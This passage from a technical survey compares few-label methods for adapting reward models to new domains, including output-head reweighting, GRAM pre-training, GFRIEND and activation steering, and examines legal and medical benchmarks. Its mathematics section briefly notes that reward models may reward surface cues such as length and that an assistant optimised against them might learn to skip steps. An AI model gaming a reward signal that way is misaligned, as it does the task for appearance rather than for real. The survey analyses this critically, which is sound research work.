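| 1 label per subset | 86.5 | 85.4 | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| 5 labels per subset | 88.5 | 87.7 | 94.7 | 93.8 |
| 10 labels per subset | 89.7 | 89.3 | 95.0 | 94.2 |
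| Best weights, chosen on the test set | 93.1 | 93.3 | 97.2 | 96.9 |

The claim does not hold for the 2B model. With one label, it scores below both the original model and the same heads weighted equally. With five, the paper reports a 0.1-point gain over the original model, but it seems to compute the two overall scores differently. The original model's 88.4 is the average of its four section scores, while the reweighted model's 88.5 is higher than the average of its own. Using the plain average for both, the reweighted 2B model is 0.7 points behind the original with five labels and 0.9 points ahead with ten. The 8B model improves by less than a point with one to five labels and by 1.0 point with ten, and the ten-label gain is the same on either calculation.

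"One to five labels" also understates how much labeling is needed. Lambert and colleagues divided the four sections into 23 subsets, and HyRe uses a separate adaptation set for each, so five labels per subset means 115 in total and ten means 230. Some subsets are small. The easiest one from MT-Bench has only 28 pairs, so ten labels would cover more than a third of it.

Using separate weights for each subset also requires knowing which subset each test pair comes from, information the original reward model does not receive. A developer who serves several domains would need a router to supply it, but a firm that handles only legal questions would not.

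With ten labels, the 2B model gained 3.4 points on Chat and 2.3 on reasoning but lost 2.5 on Chat Hard. The last row of the table shows that better weights exist, but they were chosen on the test set, so their scores overstate what any method could achieve. On the paper's overall scores, ten labels closed 43% of the gap between equal weights and these best weights for the 2B model, and 31% for the 8B model.

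Choosing carefully which pairs to label seems to have little benefit. Lee and colleagues compared random selection with picking the pairs on which the heads were most uncertain. With five labels, the difference was at most 0.4 points. With forty, uncertain pairs gave 89.8% and random ones 88.8%.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and best-of-N

A developer with labels from the target domain could fine-tune the reward model on them instead. Lee and colleagues tried both methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A reward model fine-tuned on one set reached about 73% accuracy on that set but only about 32% on the other. Reweighting improved accuracy less on the target set, but accuracy on the other set stayed about the same or rose slightly.

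An accuracy of 32% is well below chance, so the fine-tuned model reversed most of the rankings in the other set. This suggests that the two sets' standards conflict. When a user asks for something dangerous, the reply that complies usually looks more helpful, while the reply that refuses is less harmful. Fine-tuning can adjust every parameter in the network to fit one standard. HyRe leaves the network unchanged, and heads that suit the other standard keep some weight in the ensemble.

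The comparison still favours HyRe in one respect, because the fine-tuned model's loss of accuracy on harmlessness matters only if the same model has to judge both domains, and a developer can keep the original model for the other one. The comparison also provides little evidence about small adaptation sets, because the fine-tuned models learned from Anthropic's full training sets. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods with equal numbers of labels on Camelyon17, a set of images of lymph-node tissue in which the model must detect tumours in slides from an unfamiliar hospital. Reweighting did better with four or eight labelled images, and fine-tuning overtook it as the number grew towards 32. That crossover may come at a different number of labels for a reward model, but fine-tuning is at least worth trying for a firm with several hundred labelled comparisons.

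A few labels can also serve as worked examples in a general model's prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. The table compares HyRe with two 2024 models that newer models have long since surpassed.

| | Do Not Answer, no labels | Do Not Answer, 10 labels | Refusals, no labels | Refusals, 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 44.4 | 64.7 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 46.6 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
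| HyRe | 58.6 | 71.3 | 88.9 | 95.2 |

HyRe has the highest accuracy throughout, but the prompted models gained more from ten labels on Do Not Answer, 20.3 and 16.8 points compared with HyRe's 12.7. HyRe leads there because it started with higher accuracy. More examples did not always help the prompted models. With twenty, the Llama model fell to 41.2% on Do Not Answer and 44.4% on refusals. A current model might use the examples much better, so these results don't show whether a developer today should prompt or reweight.

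Lee and colleagues also used the heads for best-of-N selection among machine-written summaries that people had already rated. The summary chosen with equal weights beat a random one 61.4% of the time. With HyRe, the rate was 60.0% after one label, 62.4% after four, and 63.5% after sixteen. Lee and colleagues write that HyRe consistently outperforms equal weights here, but it did worse with one label. A single labeled pair is weak evidence about a hundred heads, and the 2B model's RewardBench score also fell with one label.

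### What reweighting cannot add

Every weight in HyRe is positive, so if all 100 heads score the wrong response higher, the weighted average does too. For example, if every head ranks the short, confident answer above the one that asks the tenant about jurisdiction, even five hundred labels would not correct the ranking. ArmoRM has a similar limit with its 19 ratings. HyRe's heads also all use the same internal representation, so they cannot add legal knowledge that the shared network lacks.

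*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, by Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, removes part of this limit by allowing negative weights. It combines several reward models, using a small calibration set to learn when to trust, ignore or invert each one. Inverting would help if every head scored the confident answer higher for the same reason. But a negative weight reverses a model's correct judgments as well as its mistakes, and a few unrepresentative labels could make the combined reward much worse.

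Lee and colleagues found the limit in practice with WILDS, a collection of datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data. They trained ensembles on four of its tasks besides Camelyon17 and measured performance with equal weights and after reweighting:

| | Task | Equal weights | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Detecting toxic comments, worst group | 58.1 | 58.1 |
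| Amazon | Predicting review ratings, worst-served reviewers | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| FMoW | Identifying land use from satellite images, worst region | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| iWildCam | Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 30.9 | 31.0 |

They suggest that HyRe works when people hold different preferences about the same kind of material. In WILDS the change is structural, for example new cameras in new places, and the heads may be unable to produce the right behaviour. The paper's appendix gives a different explanation, which is that some of these shifts leave no more room for disagreement than the training data did. The heads would then behave much alike, so reweighting them would change little. Either explanation is consistent with HyRe making little difference. A developer could tell them apart by checking whether the heads differ in accuracy on the labelled pairs.

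Camelyon17 doesn't fit the distinction very well. A new hospital is a structural change too, yet reweighting raised accuracy there from 71.5% to 75.2%. The results varied by several points between runs, so the gain may not be real.

Lee and colleagues report that reweighting improved accuracy by 20% across 32 preference datasets. These include answers written for readers at five levels of education and the preferences of ten invented people, such as a one-year-old boy learning to walk. The datasets test whether HyRe can adjust to different standards, but an invented person's preferences may be more regular than a real expert's.

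### The mathematics pairs

By far the largest gain came from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues built adaptation sets that mixed pairs from two RewardBench subsets, then tested the reweighted heads on each subset. One subset was math-prm, the only mathematics subset in RewardBench. The other contains harmless questions with alarming words, where the right response answers the question and the wrong one refuses.

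| Share of mathematics in the adaptation set | Accuracy on mathematics | Accuracy on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6 | 88.3 |
| 10% | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| 20% | 96.7 | 88.2 |
| 50% | 98.5 | 87.2 |
| 90% | 99.5 | 85.9 |
| 100% | 99.7 | 84.2 |

Drawing 10% of the adaptation set from mathematics raised accuracy on mathematics by 26 points. If the experiment used the paper's default of 32 labelled pairs, 10% is about three pairs.

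Part of this gain only recovers accuracy lost by reweighting the heads entirely for harmless questions, because the 72.6% was measured after that reweighting. With equal weights, both of the paper's 2B ensembles scored 89.8 on the reasoning section, and RewardBench counts mathematics as half of that section. If the paper followed that weighting, those ensembles ranked at least 79.6% of the mathematics pairs correctly before any reweighting, and the 8B ensemble at least 93.6%.

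The 99% accuracy is still surprising. Reweighting doesn't change the heads, so some combination of them must already have been able to separate nearly all the right solutions from the wrong ones. It would be remarkable if a small reward model could check competition mathematics that accurately, but there may be an easier way to tell the solutions apart.

Lambert and colleagues built math-prm from PRM800K, a collection of solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for competition problems, with labels on the individual steps. They kept 447 problems on which the model had made an error and paired each failed attempt with the reference solution as the correct response. A reward model could therefore score close to 100% by recognising which solution a language model wrote, without checking any mathematics.

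Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. They explain on their project page that people often skip steps, so the correct, human-written solutions in math-prm look different from the machine-written ones. *AceMath* (2024) adds that human solutions are typically shorter and less detailed, which may partly explain why reward models exceed 95% on this subset. The project page also cites findings that about 20% of PRM800K's annotations are wrong. Most of these errors may be in the labels for individual steps and not affect the pairs. But if even 2% of the 447 pairs were mislabeled, a perfect judge of mathematics would score 98%, below most of the figures in the table.

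The heads themselves offer another clue. Lee and colleagues report the difference in accuracy between the best and worst head on each subset:

| Subset | Right response and wrong response | Best head minus worst head, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive requests | Refusal and compliance | 100.0 |
| Mathematics | Human solution and failed machine solution | 96.6 |
| Unsafe requests from XSTest | Refusal and compliance | 94.8 |
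| Dangerous requests | Refusal and compliance | 93.0 |
| Code, six languages | Working program and faulty program | 76.8 to 88.4 |
| Harmless questions | Answer and refusal | 74.8 |
| Trick questions from LLMBar | Follows the instruction and misses it | 49.0 to 70.7 |

A difference of 96.6 points means that at least one head ranked no more than 3.4% of the mathematics pairs correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so that head must detect something that separates the two solutions. A head that scores long, fully explained answers higher would produce this result if the human solutions are shorter. That seems more likely than a head that learned to check algebra but scores the errors higher. The other subsets with differences above 90 points all pair a refusal with a compliant answer, and these are also easy to tell apart by their wording.

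A length preference could also explain why adapting to harmless questions worked so badly for mathematics. The wrong response to a harmless question is a refusal, which is often very short, so those labels would shift weight toward heads that score longer text higher. Adapting only to mathematics had the opposite effect and lowered accuracy on harmless questions by about four points.

The code subsets weaken this argument. A faulty program usually looks almost the same as the working one, yet the best and worst heads still differ by 77 to 88 points. The random parts of the heads may sometimes reverse a real quality signal, and this could also have happened in mathematics. A surface cue probably explains much of the 99%, but these results don't prove it.

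A better test would give the right and wrong solutions the same style, which is why Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH. Each of its 483 problems has one correct solution, rewritten by GPT-4, and nine wrong ones from various models, and the reward model has to score the correct one highest. *AceMath* reports that most reward models reach only about 30% or less. As with RewardBench 2, much of that drop could come from the format, since a model that wins 87.5% of independent comparisons wins all nine only 30% of the time. But a model that kept 95% accuracy per comparison would still reach 63%.

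The change in the rankings is more informative. A 1.4-billion-parameter model near the top on RewardBench's mathematics pairs scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench. Kim and colleagues also found that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of assistants optimised against the reward models, while scores on RewardBench's mathematics pairs hardly correlated at all. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the effect of the format by pairing each correct solution in RewardMATH with one wrong one. Judges with external tools beat ordinary prompted judges by a wider margin there than on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, as expected if style is less useful in RewardMATH.

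Lee and colleagues did not test HyRe on RewardMATH. If HyRe's weights favour heads that detect human-written solutions, the gain would mostly disappear in best-of-N, where one assistant writes every candidate. In reinforcement learning, the assistant might learn to skip steps.

The RewardMATH findings also add to the doubt about other large gains on these 447 pairs, such as DogeRM's 17 points. Overall RewardBench scores are affected too, because mathematics counts for half of the reasoning section. With ten labels, the 2B model gained 2.3 points on reasoning. An improvement of only 4.6 points on the mathematics pairs would be enough to produce that gain, even with no improvement in judging code.

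A developer can easily check for this by having one language model rewrite both solutions in each pair, without correcting the errors, and measuring accuracy again. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that minor rewording and similar meaning-preserving changes sharply reduced the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to well below chance. When they trained reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, the drop in accuracy on Chat Hard shrank by roughly half.

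## GRAM: fine-tuning a pre-trained reward model on small preference sets

HyRe leaves the network unchanged, so it can only use a few labels to choose among the judgments that its heads already produce. Fine-tuning can train the network to produce new judgments, but it usually takes far more labels. Doing most of the training in advance can reduce that number, because a new domain then requires only a small correction.

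### A reward function that learns new tasks quickly

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, tried this with robots. A person compares two short clips of a robot's movements, and a reward function learns from the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. PEBBLE, an earlier method, learned each task from scratch and needed up to 50,000 comparisons for some of them. Hejna and Sadigh first trained their reward function on ten other tasks, using a technique called model-agnostic meta-learning:

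$$\psi\leftarrow\psi-\beta\,\nabla_\psi\sum_{i}\mathcal{L}\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla_\psi\mathcal{L}(\psi,D_i),\,D_i\big)$$

Here ψ stands for the weights, D_i for the comparisons from task i, and α and β for two learning rates. The expression in the large brackets is the loss after one practice step on task i. The update therefore moves the weights toward values that do well after a step of fine-tuning, even if they do badly before it.

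Suppose the reward function has a single weight. The best weight is 0 for task A, where one gradient step removes 90% of the error, and 1 for task B, where one step removes only 9%. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at 0.09 because task A has the steeper loss, and one step on task B from there reaches only 0.17. Meta-learning settles at 0.89, near the best weight for task B, because task A can be learned quickly afterwards. From there, one step reaches 0.09 on task A and 0.90 on task B.

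On six new simulated tasks, the method generally matched PEBBLE's results with a twentieth of the comparisons. A program that knew the true reward labelled these comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh also trained robots with comparisons from real people. The method selected clips on which an ensemble of reward functions disagreed, but people often could not tell those clips apart, a problem that could also affect expert labelling. The researchers let people skip such questions and chose more of the clips at random.

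Pre-training on earlier tasks can also slow learning. In one task, the robot could close a door by slamming its arm into it, but the pre-trained reward function slowed learning by encouraging the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better than adapting when a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

### How GRAM trains before the target labels arrive

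Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, brought advance training to language-model reward models, but without the practice steps. GRAM is a generative reward model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts the letter of the better one. The researchers built versions on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and trained them in two stages:

1. The model learns to write two responses to each prompt, one after the other. This stage needs no labels, and another language model can supply the responses.
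2. The model learns to predict which response people preferred, using general-purpose preference pairs.

A developer can then fine-tune the model on a small set from the target domain. The first stage minimises

$$-\log\pi(y_a\mid x)-\log\pi(y_b\mid x,y_a)$$

where x is the prompt and y_a and y_b are the responses. The second term trains the model to predict one response after reading the other, which should help it represent how two answers to the same question differ. The preference labels then have less to teach, since they only need to indicate which differences matter. When the researchers left out the second term, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 1.9 points. Leaving out the whole first stage cost 3.9.

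The second stage also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as 90% certain. If d is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the other, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(d)+0.1\,d$$

The ordinary loss always falls as d grows, so training can keep increasing the model's confidence on pairs it already ranks correctly. The smoothed loss is lowest at d = 2.2, where the model gives the right letter a probability of 90%. In the 3-billion-parameter version, smoothing raised accuracy on RewardBench from 82.1% to 83.6%. Much weaker smoothing worked best on held-out pairs from the training dataset, which suggests that smoothing mainly helps on unfamiliar data.

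The 8-billion-parameter GRAM scored 85.1% on RewardBench, compared with 80.0% for an ordinary generative model and 74.1% for a scalar model trained on the same preference data. But the scalar model beat the ordinary generative one on held-out pairs from that data (69.3% to 66.8%), and Wang and colleagues conclude that scalar models overfit more easily. This may matter little with enough data, since Skywork-Reward-V2 is also a scalar model and scores far higher on RewardBench than all three.

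### How many target pairs GRAM needs

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GRAM on up to 10,000 preference pairs from each of two domains, summarization and harmlessness. They compared it with models trained from scratch on the same pairs, and with models trained on the full sets of 92,000 summarization pairs and 42,000 harmlessness pairs.

With 3,000 summary pairs, GRAM reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 77.8% for the model trained on all 92,000. GRAM achieved 92% of that model's gain over chance with about 3% of the labels. The researchers consider 1,000 to 3,000 pairs enough for a good reward model on either target. For summaries, accuracy seems to level off by about 3,000 pairs. However, the model trained on the full set started from plain Llama, and GRAM itself might have gained more from 92,000 pairs.

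Summaries were not really a new domain for GRAM, because its general training data already contained some. Another experiment varied the first stage and then fine-tuned every model on 5,000 labelled summary pairs:

| Unlabelled training | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| 100,000 general response pairs, without summaries | 67.4 |
| 100,000 general response pairs, with some summaries | 71.6 |
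| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7 |

The most relevant figure for a field missing from the general data is 67.4%. This is 10.9 points above training from scratch but well below the headline result, even with more target labels. A law firm might do better by generating two answers to each of its clients' old questions and using those pairs in the first stage. These pairs may help less than the summaries did, because the summaries came from the same collection as the labelled pairs.

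In the DIAL experiments, learning to predict target text did not help with translated questions or noisy posts. Those reward models never received target labels, whereas GRAM did. Perhaps training on the text makes later labels more useful without teaching the model which answers are better.

The 56.5% for training from scratch looks low for 5,000 pairs. If that model used the batch size of 256 that Wang and colleagues give for their other baselines, one pass through the data would have taken only 20 updates. A longer run might have narrowed the gap.

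*GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to written reasoning. A separate model writes explanations for existing preference labels, and the reward model learns from these explanations. The reward model then labels new pairs, and the separate model explains those labels too. After fine-tuning on 1,000 pairs about science and engineering, GRAM-R² beat a model trained from scratch on the same pairs by 17.1 points. But the pairs came from HelpSteer3, which the researchers had already used to train GRAM-R², so the comparison probably overstates how well it would learn a new field from 1,000 labels.

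### GFRIEND: more training examples from each label

A language model can generate many explanations for a single preference label. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, use this to expand a small set of pairs:

1. They fine-tune a language model on questions with written reasoning.
2. The model judges each labelled pair several times, with different prompts and random seeds. It gives its reasons and does not see the label.
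3. Each judgment is right or wrong according to the label, and the model's confidence in its own wording makes it strong or weak. The four grades are 2 for a confident correct judgment, 1 for a hesitant correct one, −1 for a hesitant wrong one and −2 for a confident wrong one.
4. Every correct judgment forms a training pair with every wrong one. Two correct and three wrong judgments give six pairs.
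5. The model trains on these pairs with a weighted version of DPO, which teaches it to prefer the correct judgments.

The weight depends on the difference between the two grades, g⁺ and g⁻:

$$w=\log\big(1+e^{\alpha|g^+-g^-|}\big)$$

With α = 1, the weight is 4.0 for a confident correct judgment paired with a confident wrong one and 2.1 for two hesitant judgments, so confident mistakes receive more correction.

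The expansion adds no new human judgments. It also produces nothing when all of the model's judgments of a pair are wrong, because there is no correct one to prefer, and the model may have the most to learn from these pairs. For example, if the model always chose the short, confident answer to the tenant's question about a deposit, the solicitor's label would have no effect at this stage.

The experiments used 3,000 labelled pairs, which is a lot for "few-shot" training. One model trained on general pairs from a Skywork dataset, and another on medical pairs built from iCliniq, an online consultation service. All the trained models in the table are based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, except GenRM, a published type of generative reward model.

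| | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, 3,000 pairs | 61.2 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3, prompted | 65.0 | 62.9 | 66.4 | 51.0 |
| GenRM | 75.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 81.0 |
| GFRIEND, 3,000 pairs | 80.4 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 83.0 |

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is the strongest baseline on three of the four tests. GFRIEND beats it by two points on the medical pairs, or about ten pairs if the test used all 500 that Zhao and colleagues held out. That difference is too small to show which model is better. GFRIEND beats the scalar model by 15 points, but the scalar model scored below chance on two of the general tests, so the researchers may have trained it poorly.

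The paper's ablation is another reason for caution. The full method scored 83.9%, but accuracy fell to 66.2% without the graded weights and 67.9% without the sampled reasoning. A plain scalar model scored 68.5%, so each component alone did slightly worse than the scalar model, while the two together beat it by 15 points. With the grades above, the largest weight is less than twice the smallest for any value of α. It would be surprising if such a mild change in weighting changed accuracy by 17.7 points, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would rule out an unlucky run.

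### Activation Reward Models: steering without changing weights

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) works with far fewer labels and leaves the model's weights alone. It changes the output of some of the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. They are different from the output heads in HyRe. The method has three steps:

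1. The model reads labelled examples, each with a question about which response is better or whether a response meets a criterion. The method records every attention head's output at the last token and averages it over the examples.
2. A search finds a set of attention heads for which using these averages gives good answers on labelled examples. It runs for 600 optimisation steps.
3. When a new response arrives, the method replaces the outputs of those heads with the stored averages. It then asks whether the response meets the criterion, and the probability of "Yes" is the score.

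The averages replace examples in the prompt, so the model does not have to process those examples again for every response. The search is a form of training, even though it changes no weights.

The researchers set aside 130 labelled pairs from each of RewardBench's four sections, 520 in all, and tested on the rest. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Labelled pairs per section | Accuracy |
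|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | 0 | 72.0 |
| Prompted judge with examples | 8 | 74.6 |
| Activation Reward Model | 12 | 76.1 |
| Activation Reward Model | 20 | 76.7 |
| Activation Reward Model | 40 | 76.0 |
| Activation Reward Model | 80 | 76.9 |
| Activation Reward Model | 130 | 77.2 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 130 | 73.6 |

The strongest baseline using the same model, the judge prompted with eight examples, trails the steered model by 2.7 points overall but beats it on safety (80.0% to 78.0%) and Chat Hard (61.4% to 57.1%). GPT-4o scores 87.6% without examples.

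Almost all of the benefit comes from the first dozen labels per section. Going from 12 to 130 adds only 1.2 points, or 29 of 2,465 test pairs. A larger set may not help a steered model much, because more examples mainly make the averages more precise. By contrast, GRAM's results suggest that fine-tuning can benefit from a few thousand pairs.

The paper argues that steering works best for well-defined tasks such as safety, because a few examples can specify them. The Qwen results do not fit this claim well, since steering improved on the prompted judge without examples by 8.2 points on reasoning but only 2.1 on safety. Some of the reasoning gain could come from differences in style between the solutions in the mathematics pairs.

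The largest gains came on a new test of known biases. In one part, the wrong response is a deliberately long and repetitive summary. The prompted Qwen model chose the right summary 1.4% of the time, while the steered model reached 78.4% with 80 labelled examples. Sparse attention vectors, a method that classifies responses using the outputs of selected attention heads, reached 73.5%. But the longer summary was also wrong in the labelled examples, so the steered model may have learned only to prefer short answers. The test does not include pairs in which the longer answer is better.

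*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) concludes that binary labels are also not enough for a model to adapt to a kind of person absent from training if it only reads examples and does not change its weights. Adding the time each person took to answer solved the problem in the paper's experiments. A quick answer probably indicates a strong preference, which the label alone does not record. A developer could record these times with almost no extra effort while experts label pairs.

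### What fine-tuning can add and what it can damage

Fine-tuning can correct a ranking that all of HyRe's heads get wrong, because it changes the network and its scores. If the wrong answer scores 3 points higher, the Bradley-Terry gradient on the scores is 95% of its maximum size.

The same freedom makes overfitting more likely. If a network has 1,000 irrelevant features, such as length or the use of headings, and each favours the better response half the time, about 31 of them will match all the labels in a set of five pairs by chance. With ten pairs, about one will, and with twenty there is only about a 0.1% chance that any will. With only 100 fixed heads to choose from, fewer will match by chance. Real networks have many more features, which often overlap, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain why reweighting can work better with a handful of labels and fine-tuning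 with hundreds or thousands.

Too little training is a different problem, and it may explain why fine-tuning on a few dozen mathematics pairs hardly changed Lin and colleagues' reward model.

Fine-tuning may also reduce accuracy in domains that the small set does not cover. None of these papers measured that loss after adapting a model to a target domain:

| | Tests before adaptation or on general data | Tests after adaptation to a target |
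|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh | – | The new robot task |
| GRAM | RewardBench and a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness | The target only |
| GRAM-R² | Several general benchmarks | The target only |
| GFRIEND | Three general benchmarks | Medical pairs only |
| Activation Reward Models | – | Other pairs from the same section or type of bias |

The omission matters least for Activation Reward Models, because a developer can recover the original model by switching off the steering. With fine-tuning, the developer needs a separate copy of the old weights or adapter to do this.

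Other experiments suggest that the damage can be serious. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on either helpfulness or harmlessness preferences, the models misranked most pairs from the other set. Even innocuous labels can weaken a model. Puri and Prakash's politeness tuning removed most of the lead that sound advice had over harmful advice.

A developer can reduce this risk by mixing general pairs into the small target set, which barely lowered the accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' reward model on counselling. Zhang and colleagues had thousands of counselling pairs, so the right proportion of general pairs may be different for a set of a few hundred expert labels.

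## Law and medicine in 2026: adapted reward models against strong general models

A developer who needs to evaluate model outputs in a new field can prompt a strong general model instead of adapting a reward model. In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared general models with fine-tuned reward models on a new benchmark of 1,331 legal preference pairs.

### How LegalRewardBench got its labels

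The benchmark covers 41 tasks, mainly in Chinese law, at five levels: knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding (extracting a timeline from a case), analysis (identifying disputed issues), decision (predicting a sentence) and writing (drafting an indictment). The questions come from the team's own legal data, earlier benchmarks and past exams, and each has a reference answer. The responses come from about 30 language models with 3 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

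Annotators with legal training wrote scoring criteria for each question. Simple rules scored the few tasks with easily checked answers. A predicted prison term, for example, loses one point out of 100 for each month of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the rest against the criteria. Huang and colleagues paired responses with clearly different scores, and five master's students in law checked the pairs. The benchmark keeps only pairs for which the student who checked them agreed with the automatic score.

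The labels therefore depend on a language model as well as the students. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, two annotators agreed 84% of the time, excluding ties. They agreed on 96% of writing pairs but only 65% of analysis pairs, perhaps because the guidelines for writing tasks let them read the automatic scorer's reasons.

### General models lead, but they are also larger

The table gives accuracy for some of the 38 models tested. The prompted models judged each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and their scores are averages of the two results.

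| | Overall | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | 86.9 | 91.8 | 81.4 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 83.7 | 93.0 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 81.5 | 88.4 | 73.3 | 84.1 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-Nemotron 8B, generative reward model | 78.3 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 83.2 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.1 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 84.1 | 79.7 | 72.6 |
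| Qwen3 8B, prompted | 75.7 | 76.5 | 68.9 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 70.6 |
| LegalOne 8B, prompted | 74.7 | 83.5 | 65.8 | 80.1 | 73.8 | 54.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.9 | 68.3 | 64.9 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 67.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 68.3 | 68.1 | 65.3 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that existing fine-tuned reward models transfer less reliably to law. The best one trails Claude Opus 4.7 by 8.6 points overall, 13.4 in knowledge but only 3.8 in analysis, which suggests that missing legal knowledge is a large part of the problem. A lead on a general benchmark may not carry over to law. Skywork's Llama model beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost five points on RewardBench 2 but trails it by ten on the legal evaluation.

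Every fine-tuned reward model in the comparison has 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results mix the effect of training with the effect of size. Both Skywork models beat the prompted versions of their own base models, the Llama one by 3.5 points and the Qwen3 one by 2.5, or 1.5 if Qwen3 answers without reasoning first. Skywork's general preference training apparently helps in law. The choice of base model matters more, since the two Skywork models are 7.3 points apart. The benchmark is also in Chinese, so a weak score could reflect difficulty with the language as much as difficulty with law.

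Models trained to do legal work are not necessarily good judges of it. LegalOne, a model specialized for law, beats the prompted Qwen3 8B by 7 points in knowledge but trails it by almost 16 in writing. LegalOne might still suit DogeRM, which mainly needs a specialist's knowledge, but Huang and colleagues did not try merging.

*Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang et al., 2025) found a similar pattern in medicine. Three general practitioners compared answers to 1,026 questions about medical images. OpenAI's o1 was the most accurate judge, at 68.9%, while the medical specialist models scored 51% to 58%. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model raised its accuracy from 52.2% to 57.5%, well below the 65.3% of the 72-billion-parameter model that wrote its training answers. All these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about today's judges.

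### Training a reward model on legal pairs

Huang and colleagues' other main conclusion is that fine-tuning a legal reward model is not straightforward. They report eight trained models but describe their training results as incomplete. The training set has 39,000 pairs, with 33,000 from exam questions and 6,000 from an existing collection called LegalDelta. GPT-5.2 graded six responses to each question against a reference answer, and the best and worst became a pair.

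| Accuracy on LegalRewardBench | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Prompted, with the reference answer | 82.3 | 71.1 |
| Scalar reward model, 6,000 pairs | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| Scalar reward model, 39,000 pairs | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Generative reward model, 6,000 pairs | 76.2 | 63.8 |
| Generative reward model, 39,000 pairs | 79.0 | 70.8 |

Huang and colleagues fairly call the gains inconsistent, since training a scalar model on 6,000 pairs raised accuracy by 7.3 points with Qwen2.5 and lowered it by the same amount with Qwen3. They also call the gains limited, which is harder to defend because five of the eight models beat the prompted version of their base model. The best one, at 79.0%, matches GPT-4.1 and scores slightly above every published reward model in the test.

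Every run in the experiment also started from a general language model, so the scalar models had to learn to score responses from legal pairs alone. Starting from an existing reward model is more promising. Skywork's reward model, built on the same Qwen3 base, beats the better legal scalar model by 5.2 points. Fine-tuning it on legal pairs, much as GRAM fine-tunes a pre-trained reward model, might combine the benefits of general and legal training. The experiment also paired the best response with the worst, which left out the close calls that a model judging legal responses most needs to learn.

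Showing the judge a reference answer added 6.6 points for Qwen3 without any training. One reference can serve every response to a question, but an expert has to write it. The gain may be unusually large here, because the annotators based their scoring criteria on the same reference answers.

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) reported much larger gains on a different benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench. They gave language models 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, each with ten retrieved passages. When the passages did not contain the answer, the preferred response was to decline to answer. A language model labelled the responses, and no lawyer checked its labels.

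An 8-billion-parameter Ministral model started at 59.3% accuracy. Training on the legal pairs raised this to 61.9%, while training on general pairs about using retrieved documents raised it to 67.6%. Franzone and colleagues then rewrote some of the legal responses so that length would no longer indicate the label. Training on the revised legal pairs and the general pairs together raised accuracy to 84.9%.

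Part of that jump may come from recognising rewritten text. The paper lists 156 test pairs, but no whole number of correct answers out of 156 gives 84.9%, and its scoring method allows for rewritten refusals in the test. The test may therefore include pairs produced by the same rewriting.

The evidence from American law is more independent but mixed. The model's accuracy on questions about housing statutes rose from 54.2% to 70.4%, largely because it stopped answering "yes" to almost everything. It gained 4.3 points on bar exam questions, which was within the margin of error. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model gained only 2.2 points on the housing questions and 0.8 on the bar exam.

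### Writing the standard down

Experts' standards can also be written as a rubric, a list of criteria that award points for required content and subtract points for errors. A general model checks a response against each criterion, and the total is the reward, so nobody has to label pairs of responses.

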